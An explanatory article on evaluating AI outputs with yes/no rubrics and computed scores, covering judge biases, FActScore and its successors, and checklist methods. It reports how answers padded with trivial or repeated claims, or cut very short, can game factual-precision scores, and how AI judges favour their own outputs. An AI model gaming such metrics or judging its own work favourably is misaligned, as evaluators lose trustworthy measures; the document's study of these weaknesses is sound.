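# Scoring AI outputs with narrow questions and fixed rules

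## What it means to ask narrow questions and compute the verdict

Rubric-based evaluation is a method of grading what an AI model writes. The evaluator, usually another AI model, answers many narrow questions about the output instead of the broad question "how good is this?" The answers are usually yes or no, and a fixed formula turns them into a score. The method comes from education, where teachers mark essays against a list of criteria.

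People use models to grade other models because human graders can't keep up. A chatbot's answer to a medical worry or a customer's complaint has no single correct wording, so someone has to read it, and a program can't just check it against an answer key. Human grading remains the gold standard, but it is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce (Soumik, 2026, *Judging the Judges*). Grading with a model is cheap, at roughly two dollars to grade one model's answers to all of the chats in *Prosa*, a benchmark of about a thousand real Brazilian conversations (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026).

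A model that reads an output and answers questions about it is usually called a judge. Early results encouraged the use of judges. On MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences attached, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. But raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, since two people tossing coins would also agree half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026. The best judge after correcting for chance agreed with human preferences on 85% of the MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference. It scored only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

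### Holistic verdicts and their biases

The simplest thing to ask of a judge is a holistic verdict, which is a single overall score, label or preference, such as "8 out of 10" for one answer or "the first is better" for a pair. The judge has to combine everything that matters about the answer into that one response, and nobody else can see how it does so. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 for code quality where a human reviewer gave 2. The judge's score doesn't show where the two disagreed.

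Researchers have documented several ways in which such verdicts go wrong. The oldest concern is that a judge comparing two answers may favor one because of its position. To test for this, researchers show the judge each pair in both orders and count how often the first answer wins, which should be half the time if the judge is unbiased. Norman and colleagues measured bias as the distance from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, while the small open model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, which means that one position won about 69% of the time. Stronger judges mostly do better, though GPT-5.4 still scored 0.083. Rerunning the judge does not reveal this bias, since Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave nearly the same verdicts from run to run while strongly favoring one position.

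Studies disagree on whether AI judges favor longer answers. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so that the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of wins for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter answers, at −0.12. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any judge, including the same Llama and Gemini models. But they correlated length with the verdict over ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length. Soumik's pairs are the better test of whether padding alone can win, though the set is small.

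Style had the largest effect in Soumik's experiments. When the judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type), four of the five strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same kind of scale. GPT-4o scored +0.10. Soumik also had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges, so better readability may not fully explain the judges' preference.

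Judges can also show self-preference, a tendency to rate their own or their model family's outputs too highly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) looked only at outputs that really were worse or had failed, and measured how much more often a judge wrongly preferred or passed its own outputs than those of unrelated models. The bias was much stronger when the judge chose between two answers than when it scored one at a time, possibly because a side-by-side comparison makes it easier for a model to recognize its own writing.

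Asking the judge to explain itself does not solve the problem. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) found that judges rely on shortcuts in the prompt without acknowledging them. Having the judge score separate qualities before giving an overall verdict does not help much either. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) introduced a measure of how far a judge's overall verdicts follow from its own scores on the separate factors, and found that many widely used judges do not faithfully apply the scheme they are given. An obvious remedy is to stop asking the judge for an overall verdict and calculate it from the separate scores.

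### The design in four steps

1. Someone writes the questions. Each is a narrow question, about one checkable property of the output: "Does the reply give the correct refund period?" The writer may be an expert or a model. One such question is a criterion, a set of them is a rubric, and a yes/no rubric without weights is a checklist.
2. A judge answers every question about the output, either one at a time or all in a single pass.
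3. A scoring rule, which is a fixed procedure chosen in advance, turns the answers into a score or a verdict.
4. The evaluator reports the score together with the answers behind it.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls rubrics of this type "atomic" because the judge answers only whether a property is present, not how much of it there is. It contrasts them with "analytic" rubrics, which score a few broad qualities, such as clarity, on a scale.

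The scoring rule always returns the same verdict for the same answers, and anyone can redo the sum by hand. But the judge may answer the same question differently when asked again. Malaquias Junior and colleagues put the same questions to the same judge three times at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Some of the answers still changed, and the researchers discarded those questions.

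The choice of questions is even less mechanical, so a computed verdict still depends on human judgment, most of it exercised before the judge reads anything. *Prosa* used a model to write 12,920 criteria and then filtered out 35% of them. Besides the unstable criteria, it removed those that all 16 models under test passed, those that all of them failed, and those that the two best models failed while the worst one passed. People chose these filters, and another team with the same chats would have produced a different rubric and, to some extent, different scores.

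### Three scoring rules and one customer

Suppose a rubric has $n$ criteria, each phrased so that "yes" is the good answer. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the judge answers yes to criterion $i$ and 0 if it answers no, and let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight, which is the number of points the rubric's writer gave it.

The weighted sum adds the weights of the criteria met and divides by the points available:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

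With equal weights, the score is the share of criteria met, which is the formula *Prosa* uses. Some rubrics also include criteria for bad behavior, which have negative weights, and the points available are then the sum of the positive weights only. The score is between 0 and 1, or below 0 if penalties outweigh the points earned. Turning it into a pass or a fail requires a threshold.

The all-must-pass rule fails the whole output on a single "no":

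$$\text{pass} \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i) = 0$$

The "at most one no" rule is a notch more lenient:

$$\text{pass} \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i) \le 1$$

Suppose a customer, Ms. Okafor, writes to a shop that her coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid and that she wants her money back. The shop's policy is to refund damaged goods within five working days of receiving a photo. An AI model drafts this reply: "Dear Ms. Okafor, I'm sorry your grinder arrived damaged. Please send us a photo of the lid, and we will refund you in full within ten working days." The judge reads the policy and the reply, then answers five questions.

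| Question | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply promise a refund? | 5 | yes |
| Does it ask for a photo? | 3 | yes |
| Does it give the correct refund period? | 2 | no |
| Does it apologize for the damage? | 1 | yes |
| Does it address the customer by name? | 1 | yes |

The weighted sum is 10 out of 12, or 0.83, so the reply passes with a threshold of 0.8 and fails with a threshold of 0.9. It fails if every answer must be yes, but passes if one no is allowed. The reply and the judge's answers are the same in every case, so the verdict depends on which rule was chosen beforehand.

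Suppose instead that the reply gets the period right but refuses the refund, so that the single "no" moves to the top row. The weighted sum drops to 7 out of 12, or 0.58, but the other two rules return the same results as before because they only count answers. "At most one no" therefore passes a reply that denies the customer the money she is owed. Weights help here, but an output can still make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easier ones. The all-must-pass rule prevents this but produces more false fails, because one mistaken "no" from the judge is enough to reject a correct output.

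### Does it make judges agree?

In *Prosa*, three judges from different developers graded the same 16 models on the same chats, first holistically and then by yes/no criteria. The holistic version followed an earlier benchmark, WildBench, in which the judge reads a checklist but returns a single score from 1 to 10. Between the two judges that differed most, only 7 of the 16 models held the same rank. Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same family, first, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first. When the judges answered yes/no criteria and a formula added up the results, 14 of the 16 ranks matched, and after the filtering described above, all 16 matched.

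The 14 is the more convincing figure because Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose which criteria to drop by looking at how the same judges had graded the same 16 models, which partly explains the perfect score afterwards. They had also not yet compared the results with human ratings. Three judges can agree on a ranking and all be wrong, so *Prosa* provides good evidence of consistency but little evidence of correctness.

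### An older argument about formulas

Psychologists had this dispute long before language models existed. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces it to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each case, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were favorable or unfavorable signs for parole, which amounts to a checklist with equal weights. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting successes but much worse at predicting failures, and they left many cases undecided.

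In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered studies comparing "clinical" prediction, in which an expert looked at the information and formed an overall opinion, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combined the information. According to the passages excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Meehl cautioned that the studies covered few kinds of outcome (mostly success in training, return to crime, and recovery from serious mental illness) and that the clinicians' skill was often unknown.

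Later work strengthened the result. Grove and Meehl report a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of existing studies) of 136 comparisons between expert and formula. In 64 studies the formula was clearly better, in 64 the two were about equal, and in 8 the expert was better. In most of them the expert had all the information that went into the formula and more.

Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that experts predict less accurately than a sum because people are good at picking out and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one of his examples, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal, and gave each patient an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival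 when a statistical formula combined them.

Dawes's best-known finding concerns the weights. A regression, the standard statistical method, fits the weights to past cases so that the formula predicts the outcome as closely as possible. Dawes compared such formulas with ones that gave every factor the same weight, after putting all the factors on a common scale and pointing them in the right direction. These are the correlations with the actual outcome, where 1 is perfect prediction:

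| What was predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades (judges from Illinois) | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades (judges from Oregon) | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges in every row. They also beat the fitted weights in three of the four, because fitted weights tend to reflect chance patterns in the sample they come from. Fitted weights won on the psychiatric diagnoses, where there were 861 patients to fit them to. Dawes, quoting earlier joint work, writes that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". But Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas did better than plain sums across the larger literature, so equal weighting is only a good default.

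The older research shows that formulas predict events better than experts do, but not that they recognize a good answer better than a careful reader does. Most of those formulas were tested against a later outcome, such as whether a parolee offended again or whether a student earned the grades, although one of Dawes's four outcomes was itself a set of faculty ratings. AI rubrics are usually tested against human ratings of the same output, which are often holistic verdicts themselves. If a rubric disagrees with the raters, the disagreement counts as the rubric's error, even where nice formatting swayed the raters. For many kinds of writing, no later event could show whether the rubric or the raters were right.

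### What to watch for

How much trust an evaluation of this kind deserves depends on whether a reader can see how the verdict was reached, which biases remain, and what the questions leave out.

A reader can trace a score of 0.83 to the one "no", and from there to the words "ten working days" in the reply. But the narrow judge's reason for answering "no" is as opaque as a holistic judge's would be. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a case in which an AI agent correctly found a contract clause invalid and gave a sound reason, but a judge that checked only the reasoning failed it because a standard phrase was missing. A reviewer who can see the separate answers can find and overturn a mistake like this.

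Answer order cannot bias a judge that reads one output at a time. Using a separate evaluator for each criterion could plausibly reduce style bias too, though there is little data on this. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's guidance of October 2026 recommends this separation so that tidy formatting does not raise the score for accuracy.

Judges still favor their own outputs when the questions are narrow, a bias called self-preference. Pombal and colleagues had judges decide whether programs would pass particular software tests, a question with a definite answer. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its decisions. Yet when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written the program as if an unrelated model had. The gap shrank but remained large when they compared only code of similar difficulty.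 On simple writing instructions such as "no commas", the effect was far smaller, and for most judges it was too small to distinguish from chance. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Judges also showed about as much self-preference when they answered yes/no criteria as when they gave a single overall score. However, every judge in that comparison saw the same criteria, and only the form of the answer differed, so it doesn't show how a judge with no criteria would have done.

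The last concern is the hardest to test, because a reply loses no points for a fault that nobody thought to ask about. If the reply to Ms. Okafor had given the right refund period and then asked her to email her credit card number, it would still have earned five yeses and a perfect score under every rule above. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tests for such gaps with "unplanned misses", which are reports on a computer system's security that omit a real weakness the rubric's writer also didn't know about.

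## Checking a text claim by claim: FActScore and its successors

In the refund example, someone wrote the five questions before the judge saw the reply. That doesn't work for checking the facts in a long text, because nobody knows in advance which facts a model will state. The usual solution is to take the questions from the text itself. A model splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A judge then answers the same yes/no question about each claim: does a trusted source support it? The score is the fraction of claims that are supported.

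Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed this method to grade biographies written by AI models. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit for them, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If a text contains $N$ claims and the source supports $S$ of them, the score is

$$P = \frac{S}{N}$$

This share is the text's factual precision. Every claim has the same weight, so a birthplace counts as much as a murder conviction. A model's FActScore is the average factual precision of its texts, excluding cases where it declined to answer.

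To obtain human scores, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, and other annotators compared every claim with Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

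Grading one biography this way cost about $4, so FActScore also introduced an automatic version, in which a model looks up passages from Wikipedia and judges each claim true or false. The paper reports that the automatic score comes within two percentage points of the human score, but this requires picking the best version of the judge for each system. An accurate total is also weak evidence that the individual claims were judged correctly. A judge that labeled claims at random would have given every system 50%, which is within nine points of the human score for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT. When ChatGPT served as the judge, it labeled individual claims better than a small judge built on the open model LLaMA. But most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so some of its totals were further off than those of the small judge, whose mistakes largely canceled out. Even when a FActScore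 is accurate, the judge may therefore have been wrong to reject a particular claim.

### Unsupported does not mean false

Biographies suit this method because Wikipedia covers famous people well. For other topics, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE, a system that checks claims by web search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes its steps. A model splits the text into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own ("he" becomes a name), and drops those that don't bear on the question. A judge then compares the remaining claims with Google results.

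Song and colleagues found that SAFE's splitting step produced some claims too trivial to need checking, such as "3.2 is a number", and others that were impossible to check, such as "I am 1000% better". Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only statements about events and states that a search could confirm. Human raters compared 120 pairs of claim lists and preferred VeriScore's list to SAFE's 93% of the time. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5.

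A "no" in any of these systems means the judge found no support for the claim, which can happen for several reasons. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% could not be settled, because the claim was too vague or the results didn't mention part of it. VeriScore counts both the contradicted and the unsettled claims as unsupported.

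The choice of source therefore strongly affects the scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with five methods meant to make models more factual, and graded the results with VeriScore. When they checked the claims in the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the methods changed. Splitting the answers into claims also added noise, as two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

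Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Its precision scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Recall and the choice of K

A text can have perfect precision and still be a bad answer. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Every claim in it may be true, but it leaves out the most important part of the story. The omission doesn't lower the score because only the claims in the text are counted.

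The standard measure of completeness is recall, the share of what should be there that is there. For an open question, though, nobody can list everything that a good answer should contain. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, Wei and colleagues replaced the list with a number, $K$, which is how many supported claims a reader is assumed to want. Recall grows until the text has $K$ supported claims and then stops:

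$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that is low if either of the two is low:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

It is 0 if the source supports no claim at all. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, of which eight have support, while a cautious answer makes only two, both with support. Precision is 0.8 for the long answer and 1.0 for the short one. F1@K depends on $K$:

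| | Long answer (8 of 10) | Short answer (2 of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1@K with K = 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| F1@K with K = 10 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| F1@K with K = 20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

With $K = 10$, the short answer has a recall of 2/10, so its F1@K is 2 × 1.0 × 0.2 / 1.2, or 0.33. The long answer scores higher than the short one here, but lower when $K$ is 2.

As long as a text has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to

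$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{N + K}$$

which makes a side effect easy to see. Adding one more claim raises the expected score whenever the chance that the claim has support is greater than $S/(N+K)$, which is half the current score. With $K = 10$, the short answer would gain from any further claim with a better than one in six chance. F1@K corrects the advantage that precision gives to saying little, but it makes guessing pay for any answer that is still short of $K$.

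The choice of $K$ has a large effect on scores. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on the questions published with SAFE, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo's F1@K was 95.0 with $K$ at 64 and 66.4 with $K$ at 178. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are included. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

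Precision alone is still the worse choice, as one of their five trained models shows. The model had learned to answer in a word or a short sentence, and its biographies contained 0.6 claims on average. It had the highest precision of all the models on biographies and by far the lowest F1@K. On a second set of questions it often made no claims, and its precision was 0.10 if such answers counted as zero and 0.78 if they were left out. Training can produce this behavior by accident. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that models trained for factual precision tend to give shorter and less detailed answers.

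### Trivial, repeated and irrelevant claims

Adding trivial claims can also raise precision. If the long answer above included ten more claims that told the reader nothing new, such as "she was a person" and "she was alive at one time", its precision would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and its F1@10 from 0.80 to 0.95.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, tested how far this can go. They fine-tuned two models to write biographies consisting of obvious statements, or of the same easy facts in different words. One was Mistral 7B, a small open model, and the other was GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. They then scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without a filter called Core:

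| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

By this measure, GPT-2's platitudes are far more factual than Mistral's normal writing. SAFE's precision rose similarly, from 61.7% for Mistral's ordinary biographies to 84.8% for its trivial ones.

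Core filters the claims after the text is split and before they are checked. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, so "he is a football player" and "he plays football professionally" can't both count. It also weights each claim by how surprising it is, given a list of statements that are true of nearly everyone, such as "this person exists", and drops claims that follow from that list. Among the sets of claims that satisfy these rules, Core picks the one with the greatest total weight and sends only those claims to the judge.

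The filter clearly stops the two tricks it was built to stop. It is less certain that it keeps the right claims in text that uses neither trick, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare its selections with human ones. The filter made little difference to the scores of ordinary biographies, but it lowered the score of ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%.

A claim can also be true, new and informative but irrelevant to the question, and VeriScore gives such claims full credit. When Amatya and colleagues had a model remove them, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions, for every method that produced long answers. The true effect is probably smaller, since people who checked the removals agreed with only 55% of them. A relevance filter adds another judgment that can be wrong, and Song and colleagues had already found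 that SAFE's relevance check removed claims worth checking.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

All of these repairs still start from the claims in the answer. If a reference answer is available, the judge can also work in the opposite direction, by splitting the reference into claims and looking for each one in the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared both directions with a holistic judge. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. There were four designs, each using a single call to the judge:

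- **Candidate split:** list the claims in the candidate and check each against the reference.
- **Holistic rubric:** consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.
- **Reference split:** list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each.
- **Both split:** list and check the claims on both sides.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answer covers several readings, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. Every question came with two candidates. One was the reference itself, copied word for word, and its correct label was "supported". On TruthfulQA the other was a wrong answer, labeled "unsupported". On ASQA and QAMPARI it contained the first half of the dataset's answers, labeled "partially supported". These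 are the shares of labels that each judge got right, in percent:

| Dataset and judge | Candidate split | Holistic rubric | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | not run | not run |
| **ASQA** | | | | |
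| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | not run | not run |
| **QAMPARI** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 99.5 | not run | not run |

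On ASQA, the candidate split was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the holistic rubric, and the reference split was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. The candidate split does worse because it can miss omissions. For example, one question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the start of work and 26 October 1928 for the start of work on the arch, but the candidate gives only the 1923 date. A judge that splits the candidate finds one claim and confirms it, as Opus 4.6 did when it answered "supported". Splitting the reference produces two claims, and the second is missing from the candidate. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as incomplete with the candidate split and 87% with the reference split.

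The holistic rubric mentioned completeness and the candidate-split prompt did not, which might explain the difference in their results. Zhang tried another wording of the candidate split that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness", but on a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 still got 78% right, compared with 88% to 94% for three wordings of the holistic rubric. Asking a judge to consider omissions doesn't help much if the list it works from can't contain them.

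On TruthfulQA, the candidate split did at least as well as the holistic rubric with every judge, although the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. A bad answer here makes a false claim, which then appears on the list of claims to check. For a question about which side of the road you have to drive on, the reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer is the right-hand side. Opus 4.6 rated this "unsupported" with the candidate split but "partially supported" with the holistic rubric.

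The reference split used 28% to 29% more tokens (the units of text that models read and write) than the holistic rubric on ASQA. On QAMPARI, it used 63% to 69% more and brought almost no gain. Splitting both sides used even more tokens and was less accurate on ASQA than the reference split.

The reference split's lead may be partly due to how the datasets were built. Zhang made the incomplete answers by removing part of the expected content, and the reference split checks for missing content. The datasets also contain no complete answers with an invented detail added. The reference split would probably miss such a detail, because its prompt covers only what is in the reference.

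The ranking depends even more on what the labels mean. Zhang also labeled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers that seemed good enough. One gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, which is what the question asked, but left out when Congress had passed it. The ranking reversed under the hand labels. With Opus 4.6 as the judge, the candidate split got 54 of the 60 right, the holistic rubric 52 and the reference split 50, and the other two judges gave the same order. The gaps are tiny, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' answers. Still, the nine cases show that the best design depends on whether an answer has to match everything in the reference or only answer the question.

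A test on model-written answers supports the same conclusion. When the reference was split, judges accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers. Some of the rejected answers were incomplete, but the result suggests that this design is very strict when the reference contains many side details.

### Letting a formula give the verdict

In Zhang's study the judge gave the final label, so the study tests what to split, not whether a formula should compute the result. The prompts also asked for the verdict before the lists of claims, so the differences between the designs may come more from the instructions about what to look for than from the lists the judge wrote.

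A fixed formula would have made the candidate split worse on incomplete answers. The Sydney answer has one claim and the reference supports it, so its factual precision is 1.0, as it would be for any incomplete answer whose claims are all correct. With the reference split, it would score 1 out of 2. Opus 4.6 still recognized 56% of the incomplete ASQA answers with the candidate split, because its verdict didn't have to follow from its list of claims.

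Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, tested computed scores. They took 100 questions with reference answers and made five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with only about a fifth of its facts intact. A good score should fall with every step, which they measured with Kendall's tau, where −1 means a perfect order. Six models that gave an overall score reached between −0.70 and −0.86. Methods that split the answer and the reference into claims and computed F1 from the matches reached −0.94 to −0.96. Llama 3.3 70B was tested both ways. It reached −0.86 as a holistic judge and −0.94 when it only split the texts into claims and a small specialized model compared them.

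This is decent evidence that counting claims detects small differences that an overall score obscures. But the test suits counting unusually well, because Gharsallah and colleagues made the answers worse by changing more and more facts, and the formula measures the share of correct facts. An answer with one disastrous error and nine correct details would be a harder case.

The formula also determines whether extra information lowers an answer's score. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use a model to label the statements and a separate program to calculate the score. In their example, a model asked which country Einstein was born in answers the question and adds the population of Germany. The addition lowers F1 but not recall. They chose recall because the people who labeled their data hadn't marked down wordy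 answers.

### Describing a complete answer

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, automatically build a list of reference facts when no reference answer exists. They criticize a fixed $K$ as brittle because the right number of facts depends on the question. Their system retrieves documents about the question and extracts facts from them. A model then rates each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. Recall is the weighted sum from the refund example, with these ratings as the weights. On one set of 200 questions, the retrieved documents supported 33% of GPT-4o mini's claims, but its answers covered only 7% of the reference facts, before weighting. Models generally covered the important facts better than the rest.

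A plain list of facts still describes many good answers poorly. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, two answers can name different dishes and be equally good. If someone asks how a device developed, giving the right events in the wrong order is a mistake. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark for such cases. Models draft a structured description of a complete answer to each of 1,813 questions, and human experts correct it. Fixed rules then turn the description into separate checks. If there are seven acceptable dishes, the main check is whether the answer names at least two, and each dish also gets its own minor check. A sequence of events gets one check for each event and another for the order.

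The judge decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If $M$, $H$, $O$ and $C$ are the numbers of checks with these four results, the score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5H - 2C}{M + H + O + 2C}$$

An answer that meets seven checks and misses three scores 0.70. If it contradicts those three instead, it scores 0.08. The formula runs separately for essential, valuable and background facts, which count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%.

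The penalty for contradictions makes a measure of completeness partly measure precision too, but it applies only to facts on the list. Under Chen and colleagues' rules, including a dish outside the seven doesn't change the score, so an answer with two real dishes and an invented third isn't penalized for the invented one.

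## Rating text with yes/no checklists: CheckEval, TICK and BinEval

A judge can look up whether a claim about a person is true, but not whether a summary is coherent. Human raters usually score broad qualities like coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and a judge can do the same. Each judge then has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and two judges may differ. A checklist replaces the scale with yes/no questions about parts of the quality, and the score is usually the share of questions answered yes.

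### Turning a quality into questions

In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people and GPT-4o write the checklist together. People split each quality into smaller parts. For the fluency of a summary, these include grammar, formatting and readability. They then write a few seed questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o adds questions that cover a related point, such as whether every sentence is complete, or go into more detail, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly. Finally, it removes questions that repeat others, questions that belong to a different quality, and questions where "yes" doesn't mean the text is better. The finished checklists for summaries have about 25 questions per quality.

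People choose the parts because models often confused one quality with another, such as coherence with fluency, when they chose the parts themselves. The model did better at adding questions. Annotators found that 93% to 96% of the questions met the requirements after this step. They were less happy with the filtering and would have removed one or two more questions per quality, mostly because of overlaps.

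One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a chatbot's reply in a conversation about concerts. The bot has background information about a 2002 Creed concert so bad that four people in the audience sued. It replies that it thinks it has heard that before and that "it was really cool". To rate how natural this sounds, the judge answers eight questions. It answers yes to seven, including whether the message is clear and the tone is consistent, and no to "Does each sentence directly relate to the topic being discussed?" The score is 7/8, or 0.88. Human raters gave the reply 3 out of 3 for naturalness. G-Eval, in which the judge reasons step by step and then gives a single rating, produced 2 out of 5.

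The "no" shows exactly where the reply lost points. But none of the eight questions covers whether "really cool" is a sensible way to describe a concert that ended in a lawsuit. That question may belong under a different quality, and a reader who saw only the score of 0.88 wouldn't know about the issue.

### Questions for a single instruction

CheckEval uses the same questions for every text of a given kind. This doesn't work for a chatbot that has to follow all sorts of instructions. A recommendation letter and a math problem have few requirements in common, so each instruction needs its own list of questions.

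InFoBench, a benchmark that Qin and colleagues published in 2024, has checklists written by people for 500 instructions. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, quote one of the questions: "Is the generated recommendation letter around 250 words?" In TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model reads the instruction and writes the checklist. It usually writes two to eight questions, about the instruction's requirements or about what is generally sensible for that kind of task. When Furuhashi and colleagues gave GPT-4o TICK's prompt with an instruction to make an email about a day off more professional, one of the resulting questions was "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?"

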